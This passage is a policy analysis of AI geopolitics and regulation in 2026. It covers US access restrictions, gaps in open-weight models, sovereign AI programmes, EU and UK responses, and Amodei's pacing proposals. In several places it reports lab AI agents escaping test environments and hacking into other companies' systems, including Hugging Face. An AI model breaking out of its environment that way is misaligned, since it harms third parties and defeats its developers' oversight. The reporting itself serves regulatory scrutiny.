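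A second American supplier would not remove the political risk either. Within two weeks of the order to Anthropic, officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. A company that had switched to OpenAI for the best available model could have kept using OpenAI's existing models, but would have found GPT-5.6 restricted too. To be protected from an American order covering every lab, a company would need a model outside American control, such as an open-weight model it runs itself.

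Replacing a model can also raise new legal questions. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it can investigate attempts to defeat its safeguards. A company that had promised its clients immediate deletion would break that promise by moving their files to that model. Greenberg Traurig warns that switching to any substitute can break data rules, promises to customers or an internal approval process.

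### Should American defenders go first?

The security case for giving Americans access first is partly that defenders have little time. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Defenders have until then to find and repair the worst flaws. Each organisation with access also adds to the risk that an attacker will steal a login or an employee will misuse the model, and American officials can check a utility in Texas more easily than one abroad.

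Allies gain something from this arrangement. Apple, Google and Microsoft, whose software is used worldwide, were among Anthropic's first partners. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a hospital in Madrid gets the same update as one in Chicago. By June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, many of them presumably in products used abroad.

But an update protects only those who install it, and it can help attackers by showing them what the vendor changed. Allied countries also depend on software that no American company maintains, such as a national health records system or the controls of a local power grid. Nobody will scan these systems with Mythos if the organisations that run them cannot use it. Attacks abroad could also harm the United States. SK hynix and Samsung make much of the memory in American AI servers, so an attack that stopped their factories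 would soon affect American data centres.

Nationality is therefore a poor guide to who should get access first. Anthropic used a better one in its June expansion: how many people would suffer if someone attacked an organisation's software. That test would put a Korean chipmaker or a European maker of hospital software ahead of many American companies. It also fits Anthropic's observation that checking and repairing flaws now takes more effort than finding them, because the organisations that maintain widely used software are the ones that can repair it. Officials could still exclude a company they suspected of ties to a hostile state, as they did with the South Korean telecommunications firm.

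The case for making foreign testers wait is even weaker, because a testing institute looks for dangers in the model itself and its findings also help American officials and developers. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the British institute's exclusion from testing Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said the institute had more capacity overall than CAISI, its American counterpart. Keeping the institute out for long would deprive the United States of evidence that CAISI might not produce.

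Early access raises a fair security concern because it gives spies another target. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the institute, argues that the labs could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If Irving is right, giving another careful tester access adds little to the existing risk of theft.

Washington may also have a political reason. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argues that American officials increasingly treat the country's lead in AI as a security asset. They could see early access for foreign institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. McBride thinks a British AI strategy that relies on the AI Security Institute beyond the next two years "is unserious". The October reversal counts against his forecast, but it does little to rule out another change of mind.

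A head start of a few weeks for American defenders is reasonable when a new model can find flaws that older ones miss. ENISA's wait of about 100 days is harder to justify, because it took up between a quarter and just over half of the time Anthropic expected defenders to have.

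## What other countries use, build and regulate in response

The June shutdown alarmed leaders in Europe and Canada, as Martindale (2026) reported in *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. A country that wants to depend less on American models can switch to models anyone may download, pay to build its own, or use its laws to influence the American labs.

### How far open-weight models trail

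Open-weight models are the quickest substitute. How much a user gives up depends on how far they trail the best closed models.

Raschka calculated a gap of about three months using an index that scores models from different years on one scale. For a given open-weight model, Raschka counted back to the first day a publicly available closed model reached its score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

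A gap measured this way grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The method also excludes private models, so the labs' real lead may be longer.

Since 1 December, anyone abroad has been able to download Ergo, which matches Fable 5 on this index, less than six months after the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Fable 5. The index measures general ability, so it doesn't show whether Ergo matches Fable 5 at hacking, which was the department's concern.

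The research group Epoch AI measures hacking ability separately. In October it put open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March, scored 157, and its GPT-5.5, released in April, scored 162. Claude Mythos Preview scored 165 and the best closed models 171. Some of the scores come from only a few tests.

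Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a smaller gap. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two slightly older Chinese models with closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. AISI's lower figure does not contradict Epoch's, because AISI measured between release dates while Epoch measured back from October.

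A gap of a few months could matter a great deal to a hospital defending its network, though it makes little difference to an office that summarises documents. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in a later issue of *The Epoch Brief* that, in a controlled test, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It did so by working backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users. Both foreign defenders and attackers can use the model to look for flaws.

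The gap also varies by task. In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported that the open-weight Kimi K3 led a ranking for website coding but was well behind Fable 5 on professional knowledge work. In a test of finding several facts in a very long document, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. Losing access to the American models would probably hurt a law firm more than a web designer.

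### Who uses Chinese models

Chinese models account for most downloads of open-weight models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, people had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times, American ones 723 million times and European ones 163 million times. China had overtaken the United States in late July 2025, almost a year before the shutdown.

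Download counts are a rough measure of how much models are used. Automated software may fetch the same small model thousands of times, while a bank that downloads a large model once and offers it to 10,000 employees counts as one download. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for about three quarters of downloads, and few of these models could replace a frontier model.

OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, gives a better picture of actual use. It counts tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. In the week of 3–9 August 2026, Chinese models handled 34 trillion tokens and American ones 9 trillion, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026). In the week to 22 November, the figures were 111 trillion and 19 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume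 on OpenRouter* (2026). The November figures leave out about 80 trillion of that week's 210 trillion tokens, so the national totals appear to cover only the most popular models.

Use of Chinese models on OpenRouter more than tripled in under four months, while use of American models doubled. This growth is hard to attribute to the June order, because Chinese models were already in the lead before it. By late November they had led for 30 weeks in a row, so their lead began around the start of May, about six weeks before the order. New releases probably explain more of the growth. Global Times reported that use of one new DeepSeek version rose by 302% in one week in August.

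OpenRouter's figures also leave out the labs' own apps and APIs, the large cloud platforms, and models that companies run themselves. They don't show which countries customers are in, so they cannot show whether Europeans or Canadians switched after June.

Spending data differ from token counts, at least in the United States. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) cites figures from the payments company Ramp showing that American businesses still buy mostly from OpenAI and Anthropic, with a minor shift towards Chinese models. Companies may use cheap Chinese models for bulk work and pay more for American ones when mistakes would be serious. Yicai also notes that Chinese developers have had trouble turning their lead in traffic into revenue.

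### What sovereign AI can secure

Sovereign AI is a country's effort to have models, chips or data centres that a foreign government cannot switch off. Few countries can secure all three.

| Layer | What a country can secure | What it cannot control |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The chips it already has | Export licences for later generations |
| Data centres | Land, power and a local operator | Sites that American cloud companies run |
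| Weights | A permanent copy of any open-weight model | Closed models, which stay with their developers |
| Staff | University places, research jobs and public contracts | Whether skilled people stay |
| Updates | Its own fixes and adaptations | Whether a foreign developer publishes its next model |

Chips are the hardest layer to secure. Bogaart et al. report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, leaving about 18% for all other countries combined.

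The European Union's programme is one of the largest. The EU and its member states planned to spend €10 billion between 2021 and 2027 on supercomputers and "AI factories", which give companies and researchers access to computing power. The EU had chosen 19 AI factory sites by October 2025. In February 2025 the European Commission added a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each.

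Its most visible result is JUPITER, a supercomputer that opened in Germany in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. If JUPITER ran nothing else, at 40% of its theoretical speed, it would take about four months to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the California and New York laws. Europe therefore has at least one public machine that could train a very large model. But many research groups share it, and replacing its chips with newer Nvidia ones would require US permission or an exemption from the licensing rules.

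In a joint trade statement in August 2025, the EU also said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips. Europe's plan to become independent in AI models therefore increases its reliance on American chips.

India approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹103.7 billion (about $1.25 billion) over five years. The government pays part of the cost of renting chips, and by late 2025 it had arranged access to about 38,000 of them. In February 2026 Sarvam, a start-up that received subsidised access to 4,096 Nvidia H100s, unveiled models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters.

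Running 4,096 H100s for six months at 40% of their theoretical speed would provide about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly a quarter of the California threshold. That is enough to train a useful model in Indian languages, but probably not one that rivals the best American models. India still gained engineers who have trained a large model from scratch, which it could not have done by downloading someone else's weights.

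France has concentrated on replacing its government's American suppliers. After the June order, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu said that France needed its own tools, and his government planned a tool for civil servants based on models from the French company Mistral. *美國限 Anthropic AI 促歐洲自主 Mistral AI 估值上看200億* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, also reports that the domestic intelligence service chose the French company ChapsVision to replace the American firm Palantir.

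A civil servant drafting a letter rarely needs the best model in the world, so Mistral can be good enough for this purpose. It publishes the weights of many of its models, and a ministry can run them on its own servers. But the company is still trying to catch up with the frontier and relies on American technology to do so, according to Nolan (2026), in *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?*

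Staff and maintenance get less attention than chips. France's advisory council on AI responded to the shutdown by calling for the country to keep its skilled people as well as control its infrastructure, according to Clubic's *Scandalisé par les restrictions des modèles Fable 5 et Mythos 5* (2026). In a survey of about 1,400 developers published by Mozilla, 24% named maintenance and updates as a challenge with open models and 22% named a lack of specialised support, while only 17% said the models were not good enough. A government that buys thousands of chips without hiring people to run them may still end up renting a hosted American model.

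The Gulf states have more money than India and fewer local developers than Europe. Both their agreements with Washington and the American AI Exports Program can give a country domestic data centres without letting it ignore American orders.

### China's draft export controls

Countries that replace American models with Chinese ones also depend on decisions in Beijing. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, whose export they would ban or restrict. The draft would ban exports of 14 of the 40 and restrict exports of the other 26, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

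China's export bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on the state's most sensitive data, and of agents that serve national defence, central government functions or critical information infrastructure. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also mentions design methods for some advanced AI chips. Few foreign companies would have had access to most of this technology even without the bans.

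The restrictions could also affect customers who want a Chinese model deployed outside China. A Chinese company would need approval to deploy a model abroad if it contained restricted technology, but not to let foreigners use the model through a website, app or API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). For example, a Chinese lab might need a licence to install a specially adapted model in a Malaysian bank's data centre, but not to let the bank use the same model on servers in China.

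China's draft controls treat the transfer of AI technology as an export but do not restrict remote use, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). The American position is almost the reverse. In June the Commerce Department tried to stop foreigners from using a hosted model, and in November it repealed its general control on sending closed-weight models abroad.

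The draft is lenient towards open-source releases, exempting technology that is already public and offering simpler licensing for new open-source exports. Foreign users of a published Kimi or DeepSeek model can therefore keep it. They have less assurance about the next version, because officials can still refuse or delay a license under the simpler process.

Chinese officials describe the revision as routine and say it targets no particular country. The ministry says most AI technology will stay freely exportable. China has a strong reason to keep its open models available, because they spread its technology among foreign developers. That reason could weaken if a Chinese lab took the lead and could earn more by keeping its best model closed. The list is not final, but exporters already have to register transfers of the listed technologies in advance.

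An American order can cut off access to a hosted American model within hours, while a Chinese order would leave users of Chinese open weights with a working model that gradually fell behind. Keeping a working model is a considerable advantage for a hospital that needs continuity, but a smaller one for a defender who needs to find flaws before attackers with newer models do.

### The EU's powers over American labs

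The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Developers of the most powerful models have to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Those duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

The European Commission can now demand documents, test a model itself and order a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lab with $50 billion in sales could owe up to $1.5 billion, far more than the maximum of $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

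The Commission may first test these powers on OpenAI and Anthropic. By mid-October its AI Office was looking into how the companies' agents had broken into other companies' systems, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that on 6 December the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies to its questions. Formal investigations could open before the end of December.

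Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, as Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and several of the agents were in test environments when they escaped. But testing in real-world conditions is not exempt. The Commission could argue that a test became a real-world one when an agent entered Hugging Face's systems. The companies could reply that they never meant the agent to leave the test environment, and that an accident does not turn research into a real-world trial.

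If the companies win that argument, the Act will not cover what labs do before they release a model, which may include some of their most dangerous work. If the Commission wins, it could obtain evidence about lab safety that the White House accord does not require the companies to publish.

European regulators cannot force a lab to release a model in Europe. A lab that dislikes the rules can launch there late or not at all. In 2024, Meta withheld a model from the EU because of what it called an unpredictable regulatory environment. The Commission's strongest penalty, an order to withdraw a model, would deny European customers access just as an American export ban would.

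### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain is trying to influence the labs through an international agreement. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

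The checks and disclosure would matter most to Britain. Its AI Security Institute has no legal right to examine a model, and in September it lost early access to some of the newest American models at the request of American officials, until they changed their minds. A compact that recognised independent testing would make another such request harder to justify, but would not forbid one unless it were binding.

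The G20 includes both the United States and China and works by consensus, so either could weaken the text or block it. The Trump administration and Britain both refused to sign the declaration at the 2025 Paris AI summit. Burnham has a better chance of winning agreement on human control of AI than on independent checks, because few governments want to oppose human control publicly.

*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. That order avoids an early quarrel with Washington but leaves Britain without enforceable rules while the negotiations continue.

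### American objections and trade pressure

The Trump administration treats many foreign technology rules as attacks on American companies. Bloomberg reported that in April 2025 the US mission to the EU wrote to the European Commission opposing a draft code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The code sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it that summer, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

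Trump has also linked technology rules to trade. In August 2025 he threatened new tariffs and restrictions on American chip exports for countries that kept digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory. In December the US Trade Representative's office threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies in response to EU digital rules, and named Mistral among those that could be affected.

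These threats mainly concerned rules on online platforms and taxes, not the AI Act's safety duties. They still matter for AI because they target chips and a successful European developer, the two things Europe would need most if it lost access to American models. An investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic could prompt similar threats, especially if it ended in a large fine.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring or credit decisions, to as late as December 2027. The proposal left the duties of frontier labs in place. American pressure may have been one reason for the proposed delay, but European companies had also asked for one.

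### Less dependence, or a higher price?

Open-weight models do the most to reduce dependence on the US government, because a country can use them immediately and no government can take them back, but they still cost money to run. Ergo, for example, has about 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it would fill almost all the memory of eight H200 chips, so an operator might use sixteen. Renting sixteen chips at an assumed $3 per chip per hour would cost about $420,000 a year, before staff costs. A large hospital group could afford this as a backup, and small groups could share one, preferably with a local data centre operator that a US order would be less likely to reach.

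National programmes offer a different kind of protection by training engineers and giving governments somewhere to run open models. They have not yet freed any country outside the United States and China from needing American chips. If new chips were restricted, those countries' existing machines would still work but would fall further behind every year.

Regulation gives foreign governments some bargaining power, but it does not reduce their dependence on American technology. American labs want European revenue, and the administration has reasons to avoid driving customers away because it wants American technology to set the world's standards. Britain had no frontier model of its own but recovered its early access in October, reportedly because a minister lobbied for it.

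So far, most of these responses have done more to make dependence on the US expensive than to reduce it. Foreign governments pay for both American services and domestic alternatives, while American labs face more rules and stronger competition from open models. The main exception is work that a six-month-old model can do well, which includes much of what offices and public services need. A country with chips, a local data centre and a few good engineers can already do this work without the US government's permission.

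## The case for speed and the case for binding rules

Foreign governments can mostly only react to American policy, which Americans are still debating. In late 2026 the best-known figures on opposing sides were David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. Both accept that a lab may choose to slow down, but they disagree about whether the law should ever require it to.

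### The argument for speed

When Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman called for a slower pace in September, Sacks told them to go ahead and slow down. He argued that they led the field, so they could "agree not to build it" if superintelligence worried them. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks objected to what he said they wanted in return: a waiver of antitrust law, which stops competitors from coordinating, and an approval process that would override product liability.

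Product liability makes companies pay for harm that their products cause. Sacks thinks this threat, together with market pressure, already pushes the labs to be careful. His argument can hold even if AI is dangerous, because liability lets the company that knows the product best decide how much care to take, and officials don't have to predict which models will be dangerous. Sacks also thinks the danger is overblown, and told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fear was "becoming a panic".

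The columnist Erick Erickson adds an argument about competition in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). He argues that an audit costs a start-up about as much as it costs a large company, while liability grows with the harm a product does. He compares AI to air travel, where the federal Civil Aeronautics Board approved no new major airlines in 40 years. Erickson disclosed that Anthropic's model Claude wrote nearly all of the column, so its less familiar claims need checking, but the airline history is well established.

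Vice President JD Vance made the same point about small firms in Paris in 2025. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, opposes rigid laws because they could become obsolete immediately. Accelerationists also argue that American rules would not bind Chinese labs. They say that if American companies wait and Chinese ones don't, the most dangerous models will still be built, but under a government that Washington cannot influence.

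Liability works poorly for the worst harms. A lab that helped cause a pandemic could not pay for it, so the damages it faced would be much smaller than the harm. The European Union will soon provide some evidence of how well liability works for lesser harms. From 9 December 2026, it will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so victims will not need to prove that the maker was careless. But the EU is adding this rule to its AI Act, not replacing the Act with it.

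### The argument for binding rules

Supporters of binding rules argue that competition gives each lab a reason to take risks that it would prefer nobody took. A company that stops to fix a problem can lose customers and researchers to one that carries on. Amodei therefore wants a legal duty, which is more than a promise. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote, as quoted by VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

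The same logic explains why a worried company might keep developing AI. A commenter on the forum LessWrong gave an example with invented numbers, in which a careful lab has an 80% chance of developing very powerful AI without disaster and its rivals have a 60% chance. If the careful lab stops and the others don't, a disaster becomes more likely. A rule that slows every lab avoids this problem, at least among the companies it covers.

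On 28 July 2026, in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They did not call for an immediate slowdown, but argued that society might need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026).

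Signers included Amodei, several of his co-founders and OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Dean Ball, the main drafter of Trump's AI Action Plan, also signed. His support suggests that people can favour rapid development and still want a way to interrupt it.

The letter soon looked less theoretical. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes how OpenAI spent months training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and discovered this only after its agents hacked Hugging Face. A lab that misses something like this during training may also misjudge when it needs to slow down.

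Amodei argued in June that political institutions were too slow for the technology. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models had struggled to program at all four years earlier and now did most of the programming at the leading labs. Kupor cites the same rapid progress as a reason not to write detailed laws. Both points can be right, and together they favour a law that sets general duties early and lets an agency update the technical details.

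Some independent researchers think Amodei asks for far too little. In July, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research and making labs more transparent, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish academic Olle Häggström compares the labs to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and argues that the driver should stop the car, not ease off the accelerator.

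### Amodei's five proposals

Amodei published an outline for legislation on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he ruled out a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes companies can build it safely.

| Proposal | What the law would require | Closest existing American rule |
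|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | An assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally; public disclosure of serious incidents | California's SB 53 requires reports on new models and summaries of risks from internal use |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders; government power to block releases, training and internal use | Voluntary federal testing |
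| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders inside each lab, with roughly the access of an employee | None; the White House accord promises outside audits |
| A speed limit | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help to improve later ones | None |
| Pacing the frontier | Limits on models whose abilities outgrow their safeguards | None |

The first proposal would move scrutiny earlier, because a model can cause harm or be stolen before any customer sees it. A report published with the product comes too late to prevent either.

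The second would give the government a power that neither California nor New York has. Amodei wants "a well-defined administrative process" so that officials can't make secret or arbitrary decisions. The AI Futures Project supports the power but doubts that a good process can prevent disputes. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the science of risk assessment is too immature for a process to do that, but he still prefers a flawed government decision to letting companies judge their own risks.

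Embedded evaluators would work somewhat like bank examiners, who sit inside large banks and check what managers tell them. In September, Amodei offered evaluators desks, access badges and company laptops, and he says Anthropic has begun working with some. Altman committed OpenAI to the same arrangement within a day.

The speed limit concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. Labs already do this in modest ways, such as having a model write code that filters training data. Amodei wants to prevent the extreme version, in which each model builds its successor without humans understanding or intervening. Under his plan, a lab could test or perhaps sell a new model during the waiting period, but not use it to make future models more capable. An agency could lengthen the wait.

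Amodei considered two methods for the fifth proposal. The government could limit the computing power that labs use for research into new capabilities, or it could stop a model that passes a capability threshold until its safeguards catch up. He now prefers the second because it rewards a lab for making its models safer. Lifland prefers the first, partly because officials would not have to judge whether a lab's safety case was convincing. A compute limit would directly reduce demand for chips.

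Parekh (2026) points out in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that the blocking powers add up to "something close to a license to train". The FRONTIER Act would let the government suspend a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Amodei's agency could stop a model earlier, if the model's safeguards were too weak for its abilities.

OpenAI published its own essay the same day, in which Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Labs would have to prove their safeguards work before going further. Parekh notes that they proposed no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. If competition is what makes caution difficult, their plan does not solve that problem.

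### What a six-week delay achieves

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, when a model learns from a huge body of data. He said the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

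The AI Futures Project estimated that if Anthropic delayed one pretraining run but kept doing research, dangerous capabilities would be postponed by a median of only two to three days. The estimate is based on the group's model of how AI progress speeds up as AI does more of the research. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

Postponing a model by six weeks can set research back by only a few days. If the postponed model would have made Anthropic's research 6% faster, researchers who spend those 42 days working with a slightly weaker model lose 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days of progress. The 6% is only an illustration, and the forecasters' model includes many more factors.

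A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. Each wait also slows work on the next model, so the delays accumulate.

| Measure | Milestone | Modelled delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run delayed six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each model | AI does all AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
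| 60- to 90-day wait for each model | AI does all AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each model | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait for each model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The last set of figures comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which uses the same AI Futures Project model as Lifland and so does not independently confirm his results. Lifland describes his waiting-period figures as medians with high uncertainty. He generously assumes that the 60- to 90-day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

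Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not add that much time. Anthropic has adopted only the 14-day version, as an experiment.

One company acting alone can achieve even less. If Anthropic actually lost six weeks of progress while a rival four weeks behind kept going, the rival would end up two weeks ahead. The first lab to reach any given capability would get there at most four weeks later than it otherwise would have. This is the forecast's best argument for a rule that covers every lab.

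The estimate measures time, but Anthropic's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment. If the six weeks prevent a theft of the model's weights, they will have been worthwhile whatever happens to the timeline. Outsiders can't easily check this, and a second commenter on LessWrong wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one pretraining run and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. The pause did not obviously hurt the company with investors, since its shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

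### Is it regulatory capture?

Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry gets rules or regulators that serve its own interests. He wrote, "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," but said they would not work for the many small, specialised models that businesses use.

Existing frontier laws mostly avoid that problem. SB 53 applies only to the largest models, and its heaviest duties fall on companies with high revenue. A hospital that adapts a small model to read X-rays has no duties under the law. These laws place duties on the companies above a size threshold, which counters Erickson's warning that Anthropic would clear such a threshold and start-ups would not.

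Sacks would have a stronger case if the rules extended to small models. VandeHei and Allen report that safety advocates worry about these too, especially ones that people can download and modify. A law that addressed this concern would cover many of the businesses Sacks wants to protect. Supporters of regulation will find it hard to both spare small developers and cover small models.

Amodei's plan also includes provisions that a company seeking protection would probably leave out. He wants federal law to be mainly a floor, so that states can pass stricter rules, and he doesn't want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. Erickson had complained that the September essay left out liability, which the November essay addresses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that the country needs regulation "in addition to" liability. Amodei would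 still hold companies liable only when they had failed to take reasonable care, a more lenient standard than Europe's strict liability.

The speed limit would most restrain the lab with the strongest model, because that lab gains the most from using its model in research. Anthropic would therefore be limiting one of its own advantages.

Developers of open-weight models have more reason to worry, because an agency might demand safeguards that they cannot maintain once people have downloaded the weights. Erickson names Meta as the most exposed competitor. Such a rule could remove cheap competition to Anthropic even if nobody intended it to.

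Sacks also questions the independence of METR, the evaluator that Amodei named as suitable for access, saying it is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". METR has since reported, awkwardly for Anthropic, that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before (ABC News, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). But METR also disclosed in its report that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. A law could settle this by letting a public body choose the evaluators and decide what they may publish.

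A rule can benefit a company and still be one the public needs. The charge of regulatory capture is weak when applied to the main duties in the plan as written, but stronger as a warning about who will staff and advise the new agency.

### Critics of both sides

Other critics distrust both the labs and the administration. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic is winning that competition, and he does not want Amodei, its chief executive, to decide how fast everyone moves. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) writes that Trump is foolish to reject regulation and that Congress should not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

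The Center for American Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, which are on opposite sides of politics, worry more about a president who restricts models in secret. They see the events of June 2026 as evidence that officials can use a vague power to act on a grudge. The agency Amodei proposes could do more harm in the wrong hands than the Commerce Department did, because it could stop a lab from training a model at all.

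This is a serious objection to his outline, because he promises a fair process but has not yet described one. It is weaker against legislation in general, since the government already restricts models without published standards, and a statute could add the deadlines and appeals that companies now lack.

### Has regulation slowed development?

Frontier labs have had duties under the EU's AI Act since August 2025 and under SB 53 since January 2026. Anthropic is subject to both laws, and METR found that the company's progress sped up over much the same period. Nobody knows how fast Anthropic would have moved without the laws, but outsiders can see no slowdown from the reporting duties.

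Restrictions on access have caused delays. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly 12 days after its limited preview, and customers lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days. These delays affected when people could use the models but did not slow the labs' work on the next ones.

The evidence therefore does not support the claim that all regulation holds back American AI. It is much less informative about the rules Amodei now proposes, two of which are meant to slow development. It also does not show whether compliance costs discourage new companies from entering the market.

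### Has speed kept the United States ahead of China?

Years of rapid development have kept American labs ahead, but Amodei says they rarely lead Chinese models by more than 6 to 12 months. In comparisons with open-weight models, the gap is about three months in general ability and longer in hacking.

Speed may not fully explain the American lead over China. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, and American companies have more computing power than Chinese ones. American progress also helps Chinese labs, which can learn from published research and train on the answers of American models.

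The shorter the lead, the larger the share of it a waiting period would use up. A rule that delayed fully automated AI research by two months would use up a sixth to a third of a lead of 6 to 12 months, but two-thirds of a three-month lead. Amodei thinks America has time for reasonable precautions if it also tightens chip controls, so he supports the AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills.

Lifland believes making superintelligence safe could take many years, longer than any lead the United States could have. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. The United States and China have agreed to a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a first step that Amodei praised, but it does not limit what either side builds.

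### Do companies keep their promises?

The record is mixed. Anthropic promised embedded evaluators in September and says it has begun working with them. OpenAI disclosed that it paused training of its most capable models that month. Either decision could put a company at a disadvantage in a close race.

But OpenAI reportedly also skipped security checks to speed up testing, although it had signed the Biden administration's safety commitments in 2023. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without British testing, it departed from a practice more than it broke a formal promise.

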